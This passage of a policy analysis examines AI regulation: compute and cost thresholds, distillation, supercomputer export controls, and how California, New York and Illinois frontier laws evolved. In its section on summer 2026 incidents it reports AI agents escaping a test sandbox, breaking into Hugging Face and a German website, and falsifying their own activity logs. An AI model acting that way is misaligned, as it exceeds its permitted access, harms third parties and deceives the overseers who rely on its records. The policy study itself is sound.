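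Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Whether that makes it too broad depends on what those systems can do. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2030 will produce a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^28 in 2025. Most of the models above the threshold will then be more capable than the ones its drafters were worried about. The threshold will be too broad if lawmakers wanted to cover only the leading systems, or if the 2025 models prove harmless. If those models were already dangerous, most of the 235 systems covered will deserve attention.

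### Distillation and computing at the time of use

Developers can also get a capable model without a large training run of their own. In distillation, they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". They can also shrink a model they already have by storing its parameters less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning).

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text generated by a teacher model with one trillion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per teacher parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 operations. The student would remain below the European threshold even if the law counted both. The law could reliably cover such a student only if it also counted the compute used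 to train the teacher, which a developer that distilled a rival's model would have no way of knowing.

According to Maldonado, New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. A distilled model isn't necessarily as dangerous as the model it learned from, since it may copy that model's style better than its rarer skills. But a developer that wanted it to have a particular skill could choose training text that teaches that skill.

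Reasoning models cause a different problem. A user with a large budget can get better answers by letting the model write far more intermediate steps, or by having it make a thousand attempts and keeping the best, and none of that computing counts toward the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them below even the European threshold. A legislature could count computing at the time of use, but developers do not know in advance how much users will buy, and cannot control it once they publish a model's weights.

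### Supercomputer export controls, 1992 to 2006

The US government had a similar problem with supercomputers. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers to countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* dates that figure to 1991 and the later limit of 85,000 to 2000, but the rule setting 85,000 appeared in January 2001. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the later figures in the table are for the third, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

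| Year announced | Licence limit | What delayed the change or limited its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 MTOPS | Japan refused to accept a higher American figure |
| 1995–96 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Rules followed the announcement by more than three months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Six-month wait after a report to Congress |
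| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Separate notification level rose only in August |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Notification level rose only in February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Notification level rose 60 days later |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Years of disagreement, then an international negotiation |

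Officials first had to deal with allies. Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, had coordinated its exports with the United States since 1984. When the Clinton administration chose a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for their agreement in 1993, Japan protested and went no higher than 1,500.

Congress added another delay in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and they needed a licence if any of several departments objected within ten days. The president could raise this notification level only after justifying the change to Congress in writing and then waiting six months.

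Exporters faced two limits that changed at different times. The rule in the Federal Register (2000) raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately but kept the notification level at 12,500 until February 26, 2001. Until then, a company exporting a 20,000 MTOPS computer had to notify the government but didn't need a licence unless an official objected. Congress later shortened the wait for raising the notification level, and the next increase took full effect in 60 days.

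Officials set the new limits by estimating which computers would soon be impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an investigation by Congress's audit office, reports that they relied on industry forecasts of what companies would be mass-producing within six months. In August 2000 they expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. A six-month wait could take up nearly all of the period that such a forecast covered.

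Wide availability is a sensible reason to drop a control that no longer works, but it doesn't show whether the technology is dangerous. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a computer of only 958 MTOPS. The law required the president to assess every significant military use of computers up to the new limit. GAO found that his August 2000 report mentioned 22 uses, although a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172. Defense officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review.

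Changing the threshold was easier than replacing MTOPS as the measure. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had already concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By 2000, engineers could use parts that needed no licence to link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence limit. One such cluster was in India. The controls were then too broad, because they covered machines whose power a buyer could get elsewhere, and too narrow, because they missed the clusters.

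Even with clustering, the controls were of some use. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because operators without a manufacturer's software had to schedule work and move data by hand. This probably slowed some weapons programmes, but GAO still judged the controls ineffective.

Even so, the MTOPS measure lasted until 2006. Commerce's technical advisers had examined three alternatives, and none solved the clustering problem. When GAO recommended a panel of experts in 2000, the Commerce and Defense Departments said they were already studying the question but gave GAO no evidence of it. Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls but that the 1997 law required him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal amendment in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207. In 2004 Commerce convened the panel,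 which agreed on a new formula.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, then had to agree to the formula, and did so in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules the following April. Ordinary rulemaking could be slow too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) took 29 months to revise a related limit on computer technology and software, although all four comments it received at the start supported a change.

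The new measure greatly reduced the number of licences required. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need one. GAO complained that the president had again failed to assess these computers' military uses, and it did not conclude that they were harmless.

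Officials raised the threshold seven times in about eight years but took more than ten years after the first warning to replace the measure it was based on. That delay is about as long as the one assumed in the worked model for cutting back a broad rule, but the repeated increases kept the cost down in the meantime. By fiscal year 2004, licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth only $35 million, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. That figure excludes any sales that companies never attempted because of the rules.

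A training-compute threshold counts the operations in a training run however many machines perform them, so clustering would not defeat it in the same way. Distillation and computing at the time of use are closer parallels to clustering, since they also achieve the controlled result in a way that the measure doesn't count. Raising or lowering the 10^26 threshold would not prevent either workaround.

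### SB 1047's cost floor and DeepSeek

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, included a cost condition to limit the drift. The bill would initially have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A separate provision would have covered expensive modifications of models that already qualified.

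At first the two conditions would have covered almost the same models. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have become stricter than the compute condition. With the 1.3-fold yearly improvement that Epoch AI projects, $100 million would buy about 2.2 times as many operations after three years. The cost condition would have exempted cheaper models without any action by the legislature.

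But a cost floor also lets models with dangerous capabilities fall outside the rule sooner. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold, the cost of reaching a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.7 million in three years. Even with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, it would cost less than $8 million.

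DeepSeek-V3 showed that a strong model could fall far below such a floor. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company described the model as comparable to GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. V3 would have fallen below SB 1047's cost floor by a factor of 18 and its compute threshold by a factor of 30.

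DeepSeek's technical report says that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips instead of renting them. Many people mistook it for the price of building DeepSeek's business. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

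The small figure is still close to the right one for the legal question, because SB 1047 would have counted the market price of the computing used in training and ignored most of the expenses that figure leaves out. The larger figure is better evidence of who could have built V3 first. Somebody copying the published method later could skip many of the failed experiments, so their cost would be between the two.

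Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act also originally included a cost floor of $100 million in compute, and that the 2026 amendments dropped it.

### Compute, revenue and capability compared

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is a useful first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it is easy to measure and can be predicted in advance. They argue that it should not determine on its own which safeguards a model needs.

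A developer can measure its compute much more easily than an outsider can. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure. The paper lists Google's Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25 operations, whereas Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only nine of the 33 models on Epoch's list have estimates that it calls high-precision, and it could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10^25. When Epoch infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator therefore needs access to the developer's records, or it will have to trust the developer's own figure for any model near the threshold.

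Revenue is easier to verify than compute, because companies already keep audited accounts, and better algorithms don't change it. It can help regulators judge which developers can afford an audit, but it is a worse guide to which models are dangerous enough to need one. A developer that gives away its weights may earn very little from a model that millions of people use. As the industry grows, more companies will also cross a fixed revenue threshold, even if their models are no more dangerous than before. A company with $20 million in sales that triples them each year will pass the state laws' $500 million threshold after three years.

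A threshold based on capabilities addresses the danger directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. Such a threshold could stay fixed as training methods improve. But developers could apply it only after training, and the result might depend on how hard the testers tried and how much computing they let the model use. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities avoids part of this problem by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, but its threshold then moves as those models improve instead of marking a fixed level of danger.

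| Line | Can the developer know before training? | How it drifts | Dangerous model it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Covers more models, while any given capability moves below it | One trained efficiently or by distillation |
| Training cost | Mostly, since prices may change | Allows more operations each year as computing gets cheaper | One trained cheaply |
| Developer's revenue | Mostly, from the previous year's accounts | Covers more companies as the industry grows | One from a start-up, or from a company that gives models away |
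| Capability | No | Little, if it is fixed and the tests remain valid | One whose skills the testers fail to bring out |

Lawmakers can combine these lines, for instance by using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which duties apply. A compute threshold that has become too broad then costs less. If an initial test cost $20,000 (an invented figure), testing all 235 models in Epoch's median forecast for 2030 would cost $4.7 million, less than the reported cost of a single DeepSeek training run. A licence that delayed each model by six months would cost far more.

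Requiring tests only for models above a compute threshold does nothing about dangerous models below it, because nobody has to test them. A legislature could set a lower threshold from the start, but that would cover many more developers. When Epoch AI published its forecast in 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 operations, about ten times the 33 it had identified above 10^25. Many of the additional developers would be small, so a threshold that low is practical only if the first duty it triggers is very light.

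## Can narrow rules be extended before harm occurs?

American states have mostly started with light duties on frontier developers and left heavier ones for later. That only works if legislatures can extend the rules in time. The worked model's base case set N, the number of years lawmakers need to extend a rule they already know is too narrow, at two. California, New York and Illinois have passed a series of frontier laws since 2025, and their dates give a first indication of whether two years is realistic.

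### From a vetoed bill to mandatory audits

The series began with a much more demanding proposal, California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these developers. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

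In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill was too narrow because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it was too broad because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, though he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

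State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 did not address Newsom's first complaint, because it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and so also misses small specialized models. But it reduced the burden on developers by dropping the yearly audits and the shutdown requirement. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "light-touch approach" that made developers explain how they managed catastrophic risk but prescribed no standard for doing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

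SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and it protects employees who report such risks. These duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

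New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The bill was stricter than SB 53 and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity."

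The amendments of March 27, 2026 removed the ban and brought most of the Act into line with California's SB 53. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large developers must fund a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that has wide power to write rules.

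Illinois adopted nearly the same text but restored the audits that California had dropped. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 315 sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The auditors check whether a company complies with the law and follows its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

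California returned to auditing on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. In CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework." The laws don't require any developer to have an audit, despite that headline. They regulate the auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state and may not review their own earlier work. Auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of these deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts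 how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

Utah tried to pass a similar law with House Bill 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia. The bill used the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and would have required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also would have required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The bill passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other objections may have contributed, but the committee vote suggests that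 opposition within the state had been weak. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

| Date | Step | Main duty added or lost | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Veto of California SB 1047 | Yearly audits and a shutdown capability lost | Never |
| September 29, 2025 | California SB 53 signed | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
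| February 2026 | Utah HB 286 opposed by the White House | Child protection plans lost | Never |
| March 27, 2026 | New York RAISE Act amended | Ban on unreasonably risky deployment lost; reports within 72 hours and an office with rulemaking power kept or added | January 1, 2027 |
| June 26, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 sent to the governor | Yearly independent audits | January 1, 2028 |
| September 9, 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 signed | Registration of AI auditors, but no duty to have an audit | January 1, 2029, with some deadlines since moved forward |

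### What drove the extensions

The intended way to extend a narrow law is to learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave society exposed. On this account, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can draw on.

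None of the extensions so far seems to have used such evidence, and little of it existed. SB 53's duties had been in force for less than six months when the Illinois bill went to the state's governor. California's Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents to the legislature and governor, but its first report isn't due until January 2027. The statute's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the report to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. New York's first report is due a year after California's.

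Copying explains more of the sequence. All three states use almost the same definitions, so Illinois legislators could focus on the audits instead of arguing again about which companies to cover. But copying can also remove duties, as it did in New York, where Hochul used California's law as the standard for scaling back the RAISE Act.

Companies' consent also mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups warned about its effects on liability and open-source work. An audit costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers already let outsiders test some of their models. The duties that disappeared were the ones that could have stopped a release or forced a shutdown. This suggests that states can extend a narrow law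 quickly until companies object, but none of the laws yet shows that they can go further.

Public incidents came too late to explain most of these steps. The first incident of summer 2026 became public on July 16, almost three weeks after the Illinois bill reached the governor. SB 813 and AB 1405 became law after the incidents, which may have helped them pass, but legislators had introduced both in February 2025. The incidents are more likely to explain Newsom's executive order, which contemplates placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a shutdown mechanism that the government can verify. That would revive part of the bill he vetoed.

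### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had been working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step, and had escaped a closed test environment. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other cases in which their agents had acted without authorization. Nobody is known to have been killed or physically injured in any of these incidents.

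SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an Office of Emergency Services official said the incident "did not meet the threshold." The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once the risk has materialized, which in practice means dozens of casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

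The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one has to be injured, but deception during a test designed to produce deception doesn't count. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this exclusion to cover the test OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Outside investigators later found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, but reasonable officials could differ on whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

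The public learned about the incidents from a victim, from companies that chose to speak and from reporters. A 15-day reporting deadline might not have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face incident any sooner, because OpenAI made its announcement well within 15 days of Hugging Face's disclosure. The deadline would have made more difference in May, when OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Reuters revealed OpenAI's connection to that incident only in September, but the deadline could have brought it to officials' attention before the July break-in.

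Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could also decide what outsiders examined. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a detailed investigation in late August. It covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers had also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. SB 53's quarterly risk summaries might have contained some of this information, but companies submit them confidentially, so the public can't tell.

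The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some threshold is reasonable, since officials could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, but the argument is weaker for this threshold, which excludes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company. California wrote the law partly to learn about the risk of models escaping control, and if developers report only after someone has been hurt, the state will learn about that risk mainly from the accidents it wants to prevent.

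The gap also makes the official evidence misleading. If companies don't have to report an escape that injures nobody, the state's yearly report could show few or no incidents in a year when several occurred, and a legislator might reasonably conclude that the law needs no extension. In the worked model, a reporting duty shortens T, the time until lawmakers know which rule was right, only if it covers the events they would learn this from.

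New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines but copied California's definition, so the incident would not have counted there either, and even a 72-hour limit would not have produced a report. The definition in the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft, is better in one respect because it requires no actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, but it leaves out deception.

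Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July break-in. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can test the claim. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues more cautiously that the state could by now have begun setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto delayed California by about two years.

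*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that evade a developer's internal security. Monitoring would help companies notice an incident sooner, but officials would benefit only if companies also had to tell them what they found.

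The request came about a week before California's legislative session ended on August 31. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote for it to take effect sooner. Without such a vote, the earliest likely date for a correction is about eighteen months after the July incident exposed the gap. That is close to the two years in the worked model, but it assumes that the legislature acts at its first opportunity and the governor agrees.

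### Three earlier narrow rules

How long older narrow rules lasted depended largely on whose agreement lawmakers needed to extend them. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a bargain between record companies and makers of recording equipment. Consumers could tape music at home, and a royalty on each digital recorder would compensate the record companies. In 1999 a court held that the Act did not apply to an early mp3 player, acknowledging that its ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act". As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, a manufacturer could avoid the royalty by having the music pass through a computer's hard drive first.

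Congress never extended the Act to such devices. It would have had to impose a new royalty on computer and electronics companies that had not agreed to one and whose customers were already getting used to products without it. The lost royalties mattered to musicians and record companies but were modest compared with the harms that frontier laws address.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had a gap that its parties could exploit. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. The missile did not break the treaty, because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once. The missile could approach from directions that American warning radars did not cover.

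Negotiating a ban on such missiles to close the gap took twelve years, because the Soviet Union had to agree to give up its own advantage. The US Senate never ratified the resulting 1979 arms control treaty, SALT II, though the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles by 1983. By then the United States had dealt with much of the danger by expanding its warning systems. Other defenses could similarly limit the harm from a gap in AI law. For example, if software companies repair the weaknesses that AI agents exploit, those agents will do less damage before lawmakers extend a law that misses them.

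The US Commerce Department extended its controls on AI chips much faster. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall under the limits and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. On October 17, 2023 the department announced a rule that also covered the new versions, and the rule applied to them within a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around the new limit, she would control it "the very next day."

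The department could move quickly because it needed no vote in Congress and no agreement from Nvidia. The extension still took a year, and it could not recall chips that Nvidia had already delivered. DeepSeek used H800 chips to train its V3 model, which matched much more expensive American models. If the controls were meant to prevent China from training such models, some of the harm was already irreversible when the extension came.

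### Legislative time and the pace of AI

SB 53's duties took effect just under twelve months after the bill was introduced, which is fast for a state law on a new subject. The RAISE Act will have taken about 22 months, from March 2025 to January 2027. Yearly audits have taken much longer. SB 1047 would have required them, but Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the first mandatory audits will begin in Illinois 39 months later.

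METR measures the capability of AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. Its estimates of the doubling time range from about seven months, for the period since 2019, to about three months, for the period since 2024. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during the year that SB 53 took and more than 800-fold in the 39 months before the first audits. Even if it doubles every seven months, it grows about 48-fold in those 39 months. These figures are not reliable forecasts, because they extend the trend far beyond the tasks METR has tested.

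The comparison also makes the laws look slower than they are. A duty to publish a safety framework applies to each new model a developer releases, so it doesn't need a new statute every time capability doubles. Duties fall behind when their contents are fixed, as with a list of reportable incidents. A list written in 2025 may leave out a danger that becomes practical only in 2026, as happened with the agents.

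Much of the delay comes after legislators have decided to act. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, was signed six months later and amended three months after that, with another nine months before taking effect. In Illinois, the requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year after the law takes effect. Some of this delay is useful because there are few auditors, and they have to learn how to examine a frontier developer. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately.

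If extending a narrow rule takes 39 months instead of the two years in the worked model, the narrow rule's expected loss rises from 16 to 21, still far below the broad rule's 96. The irreversible loss that would justify starting broad falls from 400 to 375. The longer wait also raises the chance of a catastrophe before the extension. In the earlier example with a 1 percent yearly risk, the extra fifteen months add about 125 to the expected irreversible loss if broad rules are necessary, bringing the total to about 525. This is well above the break-even value of 375, so a delay of this length could change which rule is better.

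### How a narrow law can block its own extension

A narrow law may make a stronger one harder to pass because it lets politicians say that they have dealt with the problem. After the July incident, Mission Local asked about the 2024 veto, and Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question "ignores" his signing of SB 53. The spokesperson added that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated. Voters rarely know what a statute counts as an incident, so hearing that California has an AI safety law may satisfy many people who would want a stronger one if they had read it. Public concern about AI safety also rises and falls, and a legislature that passes a weak law while concern is high may have to wait years for another chance.

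This effect did not stop the Illinois audits or the September laws in California. It probably weakens after an incident, when the existing law's failure becomes news. SB 53 even made the failure easier to see, because it gave legislators a named official to question. They could ask him at a hearing why he had received no report, and he had to answer by citing a definition that they could amend.

A narrow law can also become the most that anyone thinks reasonable to require. In New York, California's thresholds and penalties became a reason to remove stricter ones. A company that operates in several states benefits from uniform rules, and it can tell each legislature that departing from them will be expensive. If California now tried to correct its law by lowering the threshold for reporting incidents, developers could object that it no longer matched New York and Illinois. So far, though,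 states have changed the duties more readily than the definitions. New York shortened the deadline and Illinois added the audits, but neither changed whom the laws cover.

The common version isn't always acceptable either. Utah's HB 286 required roughly what California already did, plus its own rules on children, and the White House still opposed it. Opponents of all state regulation see the existing laws as a reason to stop other states from passing similar ones. Bipartisan support in Congress for stronger federal rules has grown since the incidents, notably behind the FRONTIER Act. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* reports that the act would also limit what states can require.

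A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets set conditions, creates a more durable obstacle. Under California's September laws, an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability for harm, which gives companies a reason to have audits that the state does not require. People injured by a negligent developer can ordinarily sue even where no statute covers the conduct, so lawsuits partly fill the gaps in a narrow law. They fill less of those gaps if a company can defend itself by pointing to an audit that checks only its compliance with that law. Companies that have paid for the protection will also resist any extension of the law that makes it harder to qualify.

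The three frontier laws contain another kind of safe harbour, which lets state officials accept compliance with a federal standard instead of the state's. In California and New York, officials can choose a federal standard for incident reporting only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal standard that copied the present definition would meet that test and preserve the gap. Illinois protects its main addition, outside audits, more carefully. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a federal standard can replace the Illinois rules only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous.

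## Which statutory devices make rules easier to correct?

A legislature that expects its first rule to be wrong can write a means of correction into the statute. In the worked model, such a device would shorten B, the time lawmakers need to cut back a rule they know is too broad, or N, the time they need to extend one they know is too narrow. Few devices shorten both, and nearly all require someone to act.

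| Device | Error it can correct | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated definition | Either | An agency |
| Mandatory review | Either, if somebody acts on the findings | An agency, then usually the legislature |
| Rebuttable presumption | Too broad, one model at a time | The developer, then an agency |
| Purpose clause | Either, where the wording leaves room | A court or an agency |
| Sunset clause | Too broad | Nobody to end the rule, but the legislature to keep it |
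| Conditional duty | Too narrow | Whoever decides that the trigger has occurred |
| Management-based duty | Outdated safeguards, but not wrong coverage | The developer |

### Delegated definitions

With a delegated definition, the statute names a category and an agency fills in the details. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that under US federal law, an agency can amend a definition in its own regulations, but only Congress can amend one in a statute.

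Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to block the change, or six if either asks for more time, but they can't rewrite it.

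The Commission had not used this power by July 2026, when its consolidated text still set the threshold at 10^25. France and Germany had wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on an update that September. The following April, it still hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Meanwhile, the EU's legislators proposed, negotiated and passed the whole Digital Omnibus in about eight months, and the Commission's power, which was supposed to be faster than legislation, produced no update in that time.

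The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a duty to update the threshold. But the Commission decides when an update is necessary, so the duty would be hard to enforce. In 2015 Sweden won a court case against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, largely because that law had set a deadline of December 2013. The Commission still took until 2017 to adopt those acts. Article 51(3) has no deadline, though the Omnibus sets one for a different power. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that by August 2, 2027, the Commission must identify where companies can skip AI Act duties that duplicate product safety law, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

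Article 51(3) also doesn't let the Commission change the Act's basic design. The Commission can change which models count, but it can't switch to regulating companies instead. Winter and Bullock point out that regulating models has already caused confusion about when a modified model becomes a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly answer this question. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission can issue guidelines quickly, but they don't bind the courts.

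California's SB 1047 shows how a small drafting choice can limit an agency's power to one direction. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of the bill. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have kept up with better training methods without amendment. According to Winter and Bullock, earlier versions also contemplated a definition that a regulator could update more easily.

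The final version dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost floor. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the floor. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could not have covered any newly trained model below that size, whatever threshold it chose. This limit would have risen as computing got cheaper. The agency could have corrected a law that was too broad, but it had little power to correct one that was too narrow.

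### Why legislatures hold back

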